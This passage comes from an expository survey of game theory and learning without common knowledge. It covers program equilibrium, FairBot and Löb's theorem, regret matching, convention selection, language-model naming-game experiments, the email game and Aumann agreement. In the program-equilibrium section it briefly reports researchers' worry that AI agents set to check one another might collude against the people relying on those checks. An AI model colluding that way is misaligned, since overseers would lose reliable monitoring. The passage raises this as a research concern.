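Designers of artificial agents can instead limit how deeply the agents' models of one another are nested. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an agent cannot see the full state of its surroundings, so it assigns probabilities to the possible states and updates them after each observation. In 2005 Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi extended this to interactive POMDPs, in which the state also includes models of the other agents, including what they believe and how they decide.

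A level-0 agent treats the others as part of its surroundings. A level-1 agent considers level-0 models of the others, a level-2 agent considers models up to level 1, and so on. The agent solves the simplest models first and works upwards, so the calculation always ends. Unlike a typical level-k player, the agent can weigh several models of an opponent and learn from play which fits best.

The amount of computation grows quickly with depth. If an agent considers ten models at each level, a level-3 agent may have to solve 1,000 models at the bottom. More depth also does not necessarily bring the agents closer to equilibrium. In matching pennies, suppose a level-0 Colin shows heads 60 percent of the time. A level-1 Rowena then shows heads, a level-2 Colin shows tails, a level-3 Rowena shows tails and a level-4 Colin shows heads.

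A fixed limit on depth also tends to exclude the true model of the other agent. Two level-2 agents each assume that the other is at level 1 or below, so neither prior contains a grain of truth unless a simpler model happens to produce the same behaviour. Without a grain of truth, Kalai and Lehrer's theorem does not apply.

### Programs that read each other's code

Players who can read one another's programs can use that knowledge to make commitments. In a program game, each player submits a program that takes the opponent's code as input and outputs an action. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) allows a default action, such as defection, for programs that never stop.

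The simplest cooperative program for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the program defects and that player gets at most 1. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces this program back through Rubinstein's 1998 book to articles by R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988. The program is fragile because adding a comment to one copy makes both players defect, even though the comment doesn't change how the program runs.

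A program can instead simulate its opponent, as long as it sometimes acts without simulating. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program that cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise simulates the opponent and copies the result. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations is certain to end with a run that cooperates outright, and every earlier run copies that cooperation. If ε is 5 percent, the chain has 20 runs on average. An opponent that always defects earns an average of 1.2 against this program, well below the 3 it would earn by cooperating.

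The method can fail with three players. A program that simulates both of the others starts 2 − 2ε new simulations on average. If ε is below ½, this is more than one, so the number of simulations can grow without end.

### Cooperation through proof

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) studies a program called FairBot, which searches all proofs of up to k characters for one showing that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds such a proof and defects otherwise. If the proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while it cooperates.

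Two FairBots cooperate with each other if k is large enough, although they seem bound to defect because each waits for proof that the other will cooperate. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do, and all of them got it wrong at first.

The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. If a proof system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" about some statement, it can prove the statement itself. For two FairBots, leaving aside the limit on length, the argument runs as follows:

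1. Construct a sentence L with the meaning "if L is provable, then both FairBots cooperate". Logicians have a standard method for constructing sentences that refer to themselves.
2. Suppose L is provable. The system can then also prove that L is provable. Together these give a proof that both FairBots cooperate.
3. Both FairBots would find this proof and cooperate. So if L is provable, both cooperate.
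4. But that is exactly what L means, so steps 2 and 3 have proved L.
5. L is therefore provable, and both FairBots cooperate.

Bárász and colleagues had shown something similar in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), but for idealised agents that no computer could run. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. It covers any two programs that cooperate whenever they find a suitable proof, even if their code looks nothing alike. It applies only when the length limits are "sufficiently large", which may be far more than a real program could search.

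Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, specified a complete proof system for such programs and checked their results by computer. They also settled an open question about a match between FairBot, which they call DupocBot, and CupodBot, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects. Their argument uses the fact that swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other. If the proof system treats the two actions alike, either both programs find a proof or neither does. If both did, FairBot would cooperate even though CupodBot had a valid proof that FairBot defects. So neither finds a proof, and FairBot defects while CupodBot cooperates.

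Program equilibrium makes cooperation possible but not certain, because two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. Players can also rarely read each other's full code. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, each program sees only a number that measures how similar the two programs are. In the model by Duclaux and colleagues, each program receives a probability distribution over the programs its opponent might be. In their experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, more precise information allowed more cooperation in equilibrium and led to more cooperation in a simulation where successful programs spread. They worry that AI agents assigned to check one another might cooperate against the people who rely on the checks.

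### Treating one's own choice as evidence

Agents that cannot read each other's code may still suspect that they think alike. Meulemans and colleagues define two kinds of equilibrium for self-predicting agents in this situation. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent chooses the best response to its own beliefs, including beliefs about what its choice reveals about the others, and those beliefs match the play that actually occurs. In an embedded equilibrium, the agents also agree on how their choices are related.

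Their main example is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The agents care only about the current round. Each believes with probability s that the opponent is an exact copy of itself. Otherwise, the opponent is unrelated and cooperates with some probability c. The expected payoffs are:

- **Cooperate:** 2s + 2(1 − s)c
- **Defect:** s + (1 − s)(1 + 2c)

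The expected payoff from cooperating minus that from defecting is 2s − 1, where s is the probability that the opponent is a copy, so an agent should cooperate if it thinks the opponent is more likely than not to be a copy. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold for s lies between one third and one half, depending on c, the probability that an opponent who is not a copy cooperates.

The agents can reach the threshold even if they start below it. Suppose two identical agents each begin with s = 10 percent. Both defect at first, but every round in which they act alike is evidence that they are copies. Once only a tenth of the strategies they consider, weighted by prior probability, would have defected in every round so far, s has risen to about 53 percent, and both agents cooperate from then on. But if strategies that always defect against a defector have at least a ninth of the prior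 probability, s never rises above one half and the agents always defect.

Whether they cooperate therefore depends on the prior. Meulemans and colleagues defend a high initial s by citing their agents' preference for simple worlds, which favours identical agents over different ones. This argument is reasonable for exact copies, but weaker for agents that share most of their code and differ in the part that determines whether they cooperate or defect.

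An agent that wrongly trusts its opponent loses little in the repeated game. If the opponent defects while the agent cooperates, the agent knows at once that it is not facing an exact copy, and defects from then on. In a game played only once, the agent has no earlier round from which to learn this.

A causal decision theorist would reject this reasoning even against a copy, as in Newcomb's problem. One could not tell from the agents' behaviour which reasoning they use, because Meulemans and colleagues show that an agent that falsely believes its action causes the opponent to copy it can also learn to cooperate, with the same threshold for the prior.

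Embedded equilibrium depends just as heavily on what the agents assume about their relation to one another. Agents that treat their choices as unrelated get the ordinary Nash equilibria, but if they treat each other as perfect copies, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even in a single round. The definition does not determine which assumption is right.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that, outside repeated games with known payoffs, any combination of definite strategies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some beliefs, so the concept rules out almost nothing there. They prove the same for the corresponding version of Nash equilibrium. For example, an agent may believe that any change in its behaviour would be catastrophic, and so never find out that it is wrong. Thompson sampling might correct such beliefs, but they leave extending it to embedded agents for future work.

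## Learning and convention in repeated play

A player who has met the same opponent a hundred times can count the opponent's past actions without a theory of why the opponent chose them. Rules based on these counts require little computation and no knowledge of anyone else's payoffs. It is less clear where play ends up when every player follows such a rule.

### Fictitious play

In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each player treats the record of the opponent's past moves as a forecast and chooses the best response to it. In an example game of rock-paper-scissors, a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Rowena opens with Rock and Colin with Paper. A player who finds two actions equally good keeps the current one.

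| Round | Colin's record (R, P, S) | Rowena plays | Rowena's record (R, P, S) | Colin plays | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | Rock | none | Paper | Colin |
| 2 | 0, 1, 0 | Scissors | 1, 0, 0 | Paper | Rowena |
| 3 | 0, 2, 0 | Scissors | 1, 0, 1 | Rock | Colin |
| 4 | 1, 2, 0 | Scissors | 1, 0, 2 | Rock | Colin |
| 5 | 2, 2, 0 | Paper | 1, 0, 3 | Rock | Rowena |
| 6 | 3, 2, 0 | Paper | 1, 1, 3 | Rock | Rowena |

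In round 3, for example, Colin has seen one Rock and one Scissors. He plays Rock because it draws with Rock and beats Scissors.

If they carry on, Rowena plays Scissors 3 times in a row, then Paper 7 times, Rock 11 times and Scissors 15 times. Each run is four rounds longer than the last, but the total number of rounds grows faster, so her frequencies slowly even out. After 79 rounds she has played Rock 44 percent of the time, Paper 33 percent and Scissors 23 percent. After 10,000 rounds each share is within one percentage point of a third, its share in the Nash equilibrium. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the frequencies approach equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game.

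Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that this fails outside zero-sum games. In a version of his example, a win is worth 1 and a draw or a loss is worth 0. The only equilibrium is still to play each action a third of the time. But from the same opening moves, Rowena's runs last 1, 6, 19, 48, 110 and 243 rounds. Her frequencies never settle, because each run is more than twice as long as the one before, so by the end of every run her latest action accounts for more than half of all the rounds so far.

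### Regret matching

Regret is the payoff a player would have gained by following some alternative rule, minus the payoff received. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (2000), proposed a rule called regret matching, in which players drift towards whatever they regret not having done. After the first four rounds in the table, Rowena would reason like this:

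1. She last played Scissors, so she looks back at every round in which she played it. In rounds 2, 3 and 4 Colin played Paper, Rock and Rock, and she earned 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.
2. Paper would have earned 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 in those rounds, and Rock −1 + 0 + 0 = −1.
3. Averaged over all four rounds, her regret is 3/4 for Paper and zero for Rock.
4. She divides each regret by a fixed number, large enough to leave some chance of staying put. With 5, she switches to Paper with probability 0.15 and repeats Scissors with probability 0.85.

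Suppose she repeats Scissors. If Colin plays Rock again, her regret rises to 1 for Paper and 0.2 for Rock, so next time she switches to Paper with probability 0.20 and to Rock with probability 0.04. If Colin plays Paper instead, she wins, and the chance that she switches to Paper falls to 0.08.

Fictitious play would have sent Rowena to Paper at once. Under regret matching, she may switch to any action that looks better than her last one, or she may repeat her last one. With three actions, she only has to keep six running averages, one for each possible swap, and the number of rounds played. *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, by Hart and Mas-Colell, describes an even less demanding variant in which players know their own actions and the payoffs they have received, but not how many opponents they have or what those opponents do.

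### Where vanishing regret leads

If all players use regret matching, their regrets shrink to zero and the record of their joint play approaches the set of correlated equilibria, in which no player expects to gain by ignoring the mediator's private recommendation. In symbols, a distribution ψ over combinations s is a correlated equilibrium if, for every player i, every recommended action j and every alternative k,

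Σ ψ(s)[uᵢ(k, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(s)] ≤ 0

where the sum runs over the combinations in which i plays j, and s₋ᵢ stands for the others' actions.

In Shapley's version of rock-paper-scissors, suppose the mediator picks one of the six combinations that are not draws, each with equal probability. If the mediator tells Rowena to play Rock, she knows that Colin is equally likely to play Paper or Scissors. Rock and Scissors would each win half the time and Paper would never win, so she gains nothing by disobeying. Each player wins half the rounds, compared with a third in the Nash equilibrium.

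The condition in the formula is almost identical to having no regret. If we replace ψ(s) with the share of past rounds in which the players chose s, the left side becomes the average gain player i would have made by playing k whenever they played j. Regret matching drives this gain to zero or below. In effect, if a mediator picked a past round at random and told each player to repeat their own move, no player would have reason to refuse. The players have no mediator, but the history they all observed coordinates their play.

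Some learning rules guarantee only that no single action, played in every round, would have done better than the player's actual choices. Joint play then approaches the larger set of coarse correlated equilibria, in which players must decide whether to obey a mediator before they hear its recommendation. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, a mediator can produce such an equilibrium by recommending the same action to both players, chosen with equal probability from the three. Both players average 0, and neither could do better with a fixed action. This is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player who hears "Rock" knows that the other will play Rock and switches to Paper.

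Even the weaker guarantee is enough in zero-sum games. In rock-paper-scissors, if Rowena has no regret, she has averaged at least as much as the best fixed action would have earned against Colin's frequencies, and that is never below 0. The same is true of Colin. Their payoffs add up to zero, so both average 0, and no fixed action beats either player's frequencies, which is possible only if each player used every action one third of the time.

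Hart and Mas-Colell's main theorem assumes that everyone uses regret matching. They also give a version of the procedure that removes a player's regret whatever the others do. In each round, the player solves a small system of equations to find the probabilities at which switches into and out of each action balance.

### Average play and current play

All these results concern the frequencies of past moves, which can be very different from how the players are moving now. After 10,000 rounds of fictitious play, Rowena's frequencies are almost perfectly balanced, but she repeats the same move for nearly 300 rounds in a row. An opponent who responded to her last move instead of her average would beat her almost every time.

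Play can also be erratic without being random. Yuzuru Sato, Eizo Akiyama and Doyne Farmer showed in 2002 that when rock-paper-scissors players gradually shift probability towards actions that have done well, their probabilities can move chaotically, even if the game is zero-sum. A tiny difference in starting probabilities then leads to very different play later.

People's choices can also cycle. In a 2014 experiment by Timothy Cason, Daniel Friedman and Ed Hopkins, groups of eight played games like rock-paper-scissors in continuous time and could see which actions currently had the highest payoffs. When players could change their choices only gradually, the group's mix of actions cycled clearly. Its average over time stayed fairly close to Nash equilibrium, so an experimenter who reported only averages would have concluded that the groups had reached equilibrium. The cycles were weak or absent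 when the game was played in separate rounds.

### Why no simple rule always finds a Nash equilibrium

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that no rule in a large class brings current play to a Nash equilibrium in every game. A rule is uncoupled if each player's adjustments depend on that player's own payoffs and everyone's current play, but not on the others' payoffs. The theorem covers uncoupled rules that are deterministic, run in continuous time, respond smoothly to the current state alone, and make small deviations from equilibrium die out. It holds even if only games with exactly one equilibrium are considered.

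One of their proofs uses a game by James Jordan. Three players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. In the only equilibrium, everyone plays heads half the time.

1. Suppose players 2 and 3 are at one half, but player 1 has drifted to 0.51.
2. Raising one of player 3's payoffs by about 4 percent creates a slightly different game, whose only equilibrium is exactly this state. A rule that always finds the equilibrium must keep everybody still there.
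3. Player 1's own payoffs are the same in both games. An uncoupled player 1 therefore stays at 0.51 in the original game too, and nothing pulls player 1 back towards one half.
4. The same is true of the other two players. For every small deviation to die out, the rates at which the players correct their own deviations would have to add up to something positive. They add up to zero, so the equilibrium is not stable.

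The proof does not assume that players try to raise their payoffs, so the result holds however cleverly they choose their responses. Uncoupled players know enough to meet Aumann and Brandenburger's conditions for equilibrium, but this does not guarantee that they will reach equilibrium if they start outside it.

Several changes to the setting or the goal avoid the impossibility. If players knew everyone's payoffs, they could compute the equilibrium and move straight towards it. Uncoupled rules converge in some families of games, including two-player zero-sum games, where each player can infer the opponent's payoffs from their own. These rules can also reach the set of correlated equilibria, or keep play near a Nash equilibrium most of the time.

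Players can also reach equilibrium by combining chance with a little memory. In *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2006) have each player keep their current action if no player changed action between the last two rounds and their own action was a best response. Otherwise the player chooses at random. Eventually the players choose the same equilibrium twice in a row by chance, and then nobody changes action again. This works in every game that has an equilibrium in which no player randomizes. Remembering only one round is not enough in general, though it is enough for two players whose best responses are always unique. For mixed equilibria, a longer but finite memory brings each player's long-run frequencies of play close to equilibrium.

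The rule searches blindly, so with ten players, ten actions each and a single equilibrium, the players would need about 10²⁰ rounds on average to reach it. This is consistent with the difficulty of computing equilibria in large games, and it makes the guarantee of little use except in small ones.

### How rare mistakes select a convention

Many games have several equilibria, and the question is then which one a population adopts. In the stag hunt, two hunters choose between a stag, which takes both of them to catch, and a hare, which either can catch alone:

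| | Other hunts Stag | Other hunts Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4 | 0 |
| **Hare** | 3 | 3 |

Both players hunting Stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting Hare. Stag is payoff-dominant, meaning that both players do better there. But hunting Stag is the better choice only if the other player does so with probability above ¾. Hare is risk-dominant, meaning that it is the best response if the other player is equally likely to hunt either, since Stag then has an expected payoff of 2 and Hare 3.

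In 1993 Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and separately Peyton Young, worked out what happens when people respond to recent behaviour and occasionally make mistakes. In Kandori, Mailath and Rob's model, each member of a population plays against all the others. Young's model draws players from separate groups, such as buyers and sellers, and they respond to a small sample of past play.

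In a population of 101 hunters, each hunter faces the other 100. If everyone hunts Stag and 25 switch to Hare by mistake at the same time, each remaining Stag hunter faces only 75 others who hunt Stag, so Hare does equally well and the population can move to Hare. The reverse move takes 75 simultaneous mistakes, because Stag does at least as well as Hare only when at least 75 others hunt Stag. If each person errs with a small probability ε, the probabilities of the two events are roughly proportional to ε²⁵ and ε⁷⁵. As ε shrinks, the first becomes overwhelmingly more likely, and the population spends almost all its time hunting Hare, where everyone gets 3 instead of the 4 they would get if all hunted Stag.

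A convention is called stochastically stable if the share of time players spend following it does not fall to zero as mistakes become vanishingly rare. In any two-action coordination game of this kind, with a large enough population, the stochastically stable convention is the risk-dominant one. Nax and Newton (2021) show in *Deep and shallow thinking in the long run* that risk-dominant conventions remain stable in the long run whether players expect others to repeat their last action, reason any number of steps ahead, or differ from one another in depth of reasoning. Depth matters only in the short run, unless some players choose entirely at random.

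### How long it takes

The prediction concerns the long run, which may be very long. Suppose all 101 hunters start with Stag and all of them revise their choice in every round. The chance of 25 or more mistakes in the same round gives the average wait before the convention falls:

| Probability of a mistake | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 5% | about 40 billion rounds |
| 10% | about 64,000 rounds |
| 20% | about 7 rounds |

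With a thousand hunters and a 5 percent error rate, the wait would be too long to matter. The population's starting point then determines what it does. Weidenholzer (2010), in *Coordination Games and Local Interactions*, illustrates this with Kandori and his co-authors' example of the QWERTY keyboard layout, which has too many users for independent mistakes ever to displace it, however inefficient it may be.

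Glenn Ellison replied in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (1993) that people mostly deal with a few others. He found that history largely determines play when everyone in a large population meets everyone else, but that evolutionary pressure can take over when people meet only their neighbours. If the 101 hunters stand in a circle and each plays only with the person on either side, a Stag hunter with one Hare neighbour gets 2 on average and would get 3 from Hare. So once one hunter switches to Hare by mistake, a neighbour may follow. Each then has a Hare neighbour and does better by staying with Hare, which spreads round the circle in both directions. One mistake can move the whole circle from Stag to Hare, while the reverse takes at least 50. The wait for the mistake that starts the spread no longer grows with the population.

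When players have few neighbours, the speed of convergence depends on the shape of the network. Montanari and Saberi (2008), in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models*, studied players who use the logit rule on different networks. On networks that resemble a line, a grid or a map, a cluster of the risk-dominant action can form anywhere and grow. On random networks, clusters of any size have too many links to the outside, and the time to convergence can grow exponentially with the population. Adding long-distance links to a grid can have the same effect. Real social networks contain both tight clusters and distant ties, so Ellison's argument holds for only some of them.

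*Behavioral alignment in social networks* uses simulations to count how many times players change strategy before a coordination game settles into an equilibrium. This can be any equilibrium, so the count does not measure how quickly players reach the risk-dominant convention. The paper reports that the number of changes rises when people's contacts also know one another, and falls when a few people have far more contacts than the rest.

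Convergence may be fast even without local interaction. *Fast convergence in evolutionary equilibrium selection* shows that a fully mixed population can converge quickly if noise is fairly small but not tiny. The table suggests why. At an error rate of 20 percent, the Stag convention falls within a few rounds, even though the chance of 75 or more mistakes in a round is only about 1 in 10³¹. The drawback is that many people are off the convention at any moment.

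### What counts as a mistake

Counting mistakes makes sense only if mistakes are about equally likely everywhere. James Bergin and Barton Lipman objected that people may experiment more when they are dissatisfied. If hunters err with probability ε when everyone hunts Hare but only ε⁴ when everyone hunts Stag, the probability of leaving Stag is about ε¹⁰⁰ and that of leaving Hare is about ε⁷⁵, so Stag becomes the stable convention. This requires a large difference in behaviour, since an error rate of 5 percent at Hare would mean one of 0.0006 percent at Stag. *The Evolution of Conventions under Condition-Dependent Mistakes* (Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2016) assumes a milder link, in which errors become rare faster the more a player earned in the previous period. In its model, the stag hunt ends at Stag if people keep the same partners for long enough, and at Hare if partnerships are neither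 too stable nor too volatile.

Chongmin Kim and Kam-Chau Wong showed that adding an action nobody has any reason to use can reverse the prediction. Suppose the players can also set fire to the forest, which is worse for the person who does it than either Stag or Hare, whatever others do. Each fire does great damage to Stag hunters and twice as much to Hare hunters. If one person lights a fire by mistake, Stag becomes the better choice for everybody, so a single mistake is enough to end the Hare convention.

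Local interaction weakens both objections. On the circle, a single mistake starts the spread of Hare. Under the unequal error rates it would count as four mistakes, still far fewer than the 50 needed to leave Hare. A fire affects only the neighbours, and Hare spreads back from everyone else.

The prediction also depends on people choosing best responses. In models that Weidenholzer surveys, people who copy whoever is doing best can end up with the payoff-dominant convention instead, because they see the payoff of 4 from successful stag hunts and do not weigh the risk. People who are free to move can also reach that convention, since they leave places where others hunt Hare. If moving is restricted, some may be stuck in those places, and both conventions survive.

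### Experiments with people

Nax and Newton cite four experimental studies in which play tended towards risk-dominant equilibria. One, by Raymond Battalio, Larry Samuelson and John Van Huyck (2001), compared three stag hunts in which the risk-dominant equilibrium was the worse one for the players. The games differed only in how much a player lost by failing to choose the best response, and this difference helped explain how people behaved. The logit rule takes the size of this loss into account, unlike models that only count mistakes.

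*Conventions and Local Interaction Structures* tested how neighbourhoods affect coordination. People on a circle with overlapping neighbourhoods coordinated on the payoff-dominant equilibrium less often than people in closed groups, which fits Ellison's account of how the safer action spreads. The number of neighbours on the circle made no difference in the long run.

How quickly a new convention spreads depends on whom people can observe as well as whom they deal with. *Indirect social influence and diffusion of innovations* reports an experiment in which an innovation reached 60 percent of participants about five times as fast, and 80 percent more than ten times as fast, when they could also observe people who were close to them in the network but not directly connected to them.

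According to *The Speed of Innovation Diffusion*, innovations gain local footholds and spread from there, and network experiments are consistent with this. In the experiment it cites, by Damon Centola and Andrea Baronchelli (2015), pairs of people tried to give the same name to a face. Those who met partners from the whole population soon agreed on one name, but those who dealt only with neighbours ended up with several local names. No name was safer than another, so no local convention had an advantage at its borders. Local interaction speeds up the spread of a risk-dominant action, but it can also preserve differences between equally good conventions.

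### Language models as learners

In 2025, Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli repeated the naming game with populations of language-model agents. Randomly paired agents picked names from a list, were told whether they had matched, and remembered only their own recent encounters. Shared names emerged without central coordination. Some names became the convention far more often than chance would predict, even where a single agent with no history showed no preference, so testing agents one at a time would have missed the bias. A large enough minority that always used another name could overturn an established convention. Such a minority is more effective than the independent mistakes in Kandori, Mailath and Rob's model, because its members do not switch back to the established name.

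It is less certain that language models learn in the way the convergence theorems require. In a 2025 paper, Chanwoo Park, Xiangyu Liu, Asuman Ozdaglar and Kaiqing Zhang measured models' regret in repeated decisions and games. Regret often shrank as it would for a good learning algorithm, but in some simple cases GPT-4 (2023) failed to keep it low. When regret does not vanish, the agents' joint play is not guaranteed to approach even a coarse correlated equilibrium.

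## Coordination, agreement and trade without common knowledge

A population can form a convention by adapting to past play, without common knowledge. People in a new situation have no past play to adapt to, and standard results about how they coordinate, agree and trade assume that some fact is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. If this assumption fails, players may make mistakes because they lack information or because they reason imperfectly, and these two problems have different remedies.

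### The email game

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein 1989) showed that two players can know a great deal about each other's knowledge and still be unable to coordinate. In a simplified version, Rowena and Colin each decide whether to invest in a joint project. Conditions are bad with probability 0.51 and good with probability 0.49, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*. An investor gains 2 if conditions are good and the other player invests too, and loses 4 otherwise. A player who stays out gets 0. If good conditions were common knowledge, both players investing would be an equilibrium.

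Only Rowena learns what the conditions are. If they are good, her computer automatically emails Colin's, which automatically confirms receipt. Her computer then confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1 percent chance of not arriving, and the exchange stops at the first failure, after 100 messages on average. The players see only how many messages their own computer has sent. They reason as follows:

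1. If conditions are bad, Rowena knows it and stays out.
2. If Colin receives nothing, conditions are bad with a probability of about 99 percent, so he stays out.
3. Suppose Rowena's computer sends a message and receives no confirmation. Either her message failed or Colin's confirmation did. The first is slightly more likely, at 50.25 percent, because the second can happen only if her message arrived. If her message failed, Colin stays out. Investing is therefore worth at most 0.4975 × 2 − 0.5025 × 4 ≈ −1.02 to her, and she stays out.
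4. Suppose Colin receives one message and his confirmation goes unanswered. He knows that conditions are good, but it is slightly more likely than not that Rowena is in the position described in step 3. He stays out too.
5. The same argument applies after any number of messages.

In the only equilibrium, both players ignore the messages and stay out. They do so even after 100 messages, when each knows that conditions are good, knows that the other knows, and so on through dozens of layers. They reason correctly but lack information, because neither can tell whose message failed.

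Fewer confirmations would help. If Rowena's computer sent one message and Colin's never replied, she would be 99 percent sure that he had received it. Colin would have good reason to invest on receiving the message, and if he did, investing would be worth 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 4 = 1.94 to Rowena.

*Faulty Communication* shows that coordination still fails with more realistic timing, and in larger groups whose members meet publicly but never all together. A mediator who informs both players symmetrically, as in *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"*, can avoid this problem. Suppose the mediator sends each player a separate message when conditions are good, and each message again has a 1 percent chance of failing. A player who receives the message is 99 percent sure that the other has it too, so both can invest, although neither knows that the other knows. With these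 payoffs, this works as long as each message fails no more than a third of the time.

### Common p-belief

The number of layers is therefore a poor measure of how close players are to common knowledge. Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, proposed a better measure called common p-belief, which keeps every layer but allows some doubt at each. A fact is common p-belief if everyone gives it a probability of at least p, everyone gives a probability of at least p to everyone doing so, and the same holds at every further layer.

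One can check for common p-belief without going through endless layers of beliefs about beliefs by finding an event that everyone believes with probability at least p whenever it occurs. If everyone also believes the fact with probability at least p whenever the event occurs, the fact is common p-belief at those times. With the mediator, the event "both messages arrived" meets this test for p = 0.99.

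In the email game, no event meets the test for any p above 0.4975. However many messages the event requires, a player whose computer has sent just enough cannot be sure that the last one arrived. Each player would need to be at least two thirds sure that the other will invest, so both stay out. If a failed investment lost 1 instead of 4, they would need to be only one third sure. Rowena could then invest whenever conditions were good, and Colin whenever he received a message. Rubinstein's result therefore depends on how much a player loses by investing alone.

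Monderer and Samet showed that common p-belief approximately restores the standard results. If the payoffs are very likely to be common p-belief, with p close to 1, players can come close to any equilibrium they would have under common knowledge, in the sense that no player would gain much by deviating.

### Players who stop reasoning early

In the email game, the case for staying out takes one more step of reasoning with each message, and people usually take only a few steps. Suppose a level-0 player invests on learning that conditions are good, without thinking about the other player. Each higher level responds to the level below:

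| Level | Messages Rowena must receive before investing | Messages Colin must receive before investing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |

Two level-3 players both invest if the first four messages arrive, which happens 96 percent of the time when conditions are good. Fully rational players never invest, so limited reasoning allows players to coordinate despite missing information.

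Stopping the reasoning early helps only if level-0 players trust good news. If they tossed a coin instead, a level-1 player would expect to lose 1 on average by investing and would stay out, as would players at every higher level.

A 2014 experiment by Kyle Thomas, Peter DeScioli, Omar Haque and Steven Pinker suggests that people distinguish common knowledge from weaker kinds of shared knowledge. Participants could work alone for a guaranteed profit or try to work with a partner for a higher one, which they received only if the partner made the same choice. More of them tried to work together when a loudspeaker announced the payoffs than when the partners learned them through a messenger or separately. However, people may treat a public announcement as a cue to cooperate without reasoning about what each person knows the other knows.

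### Why estimates must match

In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that people with a common prior cannot "agree to disagree". If two people start with the same prior, update it by Bayes' rule, and have common knowledge of each other's probability for some event, the two probabilities must be equal. This holds even if they have seen different evidence and neither knows what the other has seen.

Stating an estimate once may not be enough to make it common knowledge. Suppose someone draws a card at random from nine cards numbered 1 to 9. Rowena learns whether it is in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Colin learns whether it is in 1–4, in 5–8, or is the 9. They want to estimate the probability that the card is a 3 or a 4. The card is a 1.

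1. Rowena knows that the card is a 1, 2 or 3, so she says ⅓. She would have said the same for 4–6 and zero for 7–9, so both now know that the card is no higher than 6.
2. Colin knows that the card is between 1 and 4, and says ½. With a 5 or 6 he would have said zero, so both now know that the card is no higher than 4.
3. Rowena says ⅓ again. If her group were 4–6, she would now know that the card was a 4 and would have said 1. Colin can therefore rule out the 4.
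4. Colin says ⅓, and they agree.

Rowena never changes her estimate, but by repeating it she gives Colin the information he needs. They disagree at first only because they lack information about each other's evidence, and the conversation gives them enough of it to agree.

Agreement does not guarantee an accurate answer. Suppose Rowena and Colin each toss a coin in private and estimate the probability that the results match. Both say ½, so they agree immediately, although they could settle the question by sharing their results. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists the accuracy of agreed estimates among the questions that research on agreement had left open.

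As with coordination, small doubts have only a small effect on agreement. If the two probabilities are common p-belief rather than common knowledge, they can differ by at most 1 − p. With p = 0.9, one person may be certain of something that the other considers 90 percent likely.

### How much talking and computing agreement takes

In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson (2005) asked whether reaching agreement through conversation might take too long for real people. Suppose two people with a common prior take turns stating their estimates of a quantity between 0 and 1. Aaronson proved that after at most 1/(δε²) messages, their estimates differ by no more than ε with probability at least 1 − δ. To agree within ¼ with probability at least ¾, they need at most 64 messages, no matter how much each of them knows.

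The proof tracks the average of the squared estimates over all possible situations. A listener's new estimate combines the information in the speaker's estimate with the listener's own evidence. Its average square therefore exceeds that of the speaker's estimate by the average squared difference between the two. As long as the estimates differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, each message adds more than δε². The average square cannot exceed 1, so there can be at most 1/(δε²) such messages.

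Instead of exchanging exact numbers, two people could even just say whether their estimates are "high", "medium" or "low" compared with what an outsider who had heard the conversation would estimate. The number of messages still grows in proportion to 1/(δε²), although the constant in Aaronson's proof is 3,072. To agree exactly, they have to tell each other everything they know in the worst case.

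The calculations are a bigger obstacle. In Aaronson's procedure, people with limited computing power estimate probabilities by sampling possible situations. A small sampling error could change a message completely, so they add random noise to their messages to hide it. Even a referee with unlimited computing power could hardly distinguish their conversation from one between perfect Bayesians. The time they need to agree within ε with probability 1 − δ does not depend on how much they know, but it grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶). For agreement within ¼ with probability ¾, that expression is 262,144. Aaronson acknowledges that the procedure is impractical.

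Aaronson nevertheless concludes that complexity is not the main barrier to agreement, and blames the assumption of a common prior. The evidence for this is good for conversation but much weaker for computation. The bound on the conversation's length is also only an expected value under the shared prior, so the two people may talk for much longer if that prior is badly wrong.

### Disagreement among imperfect Bayesians

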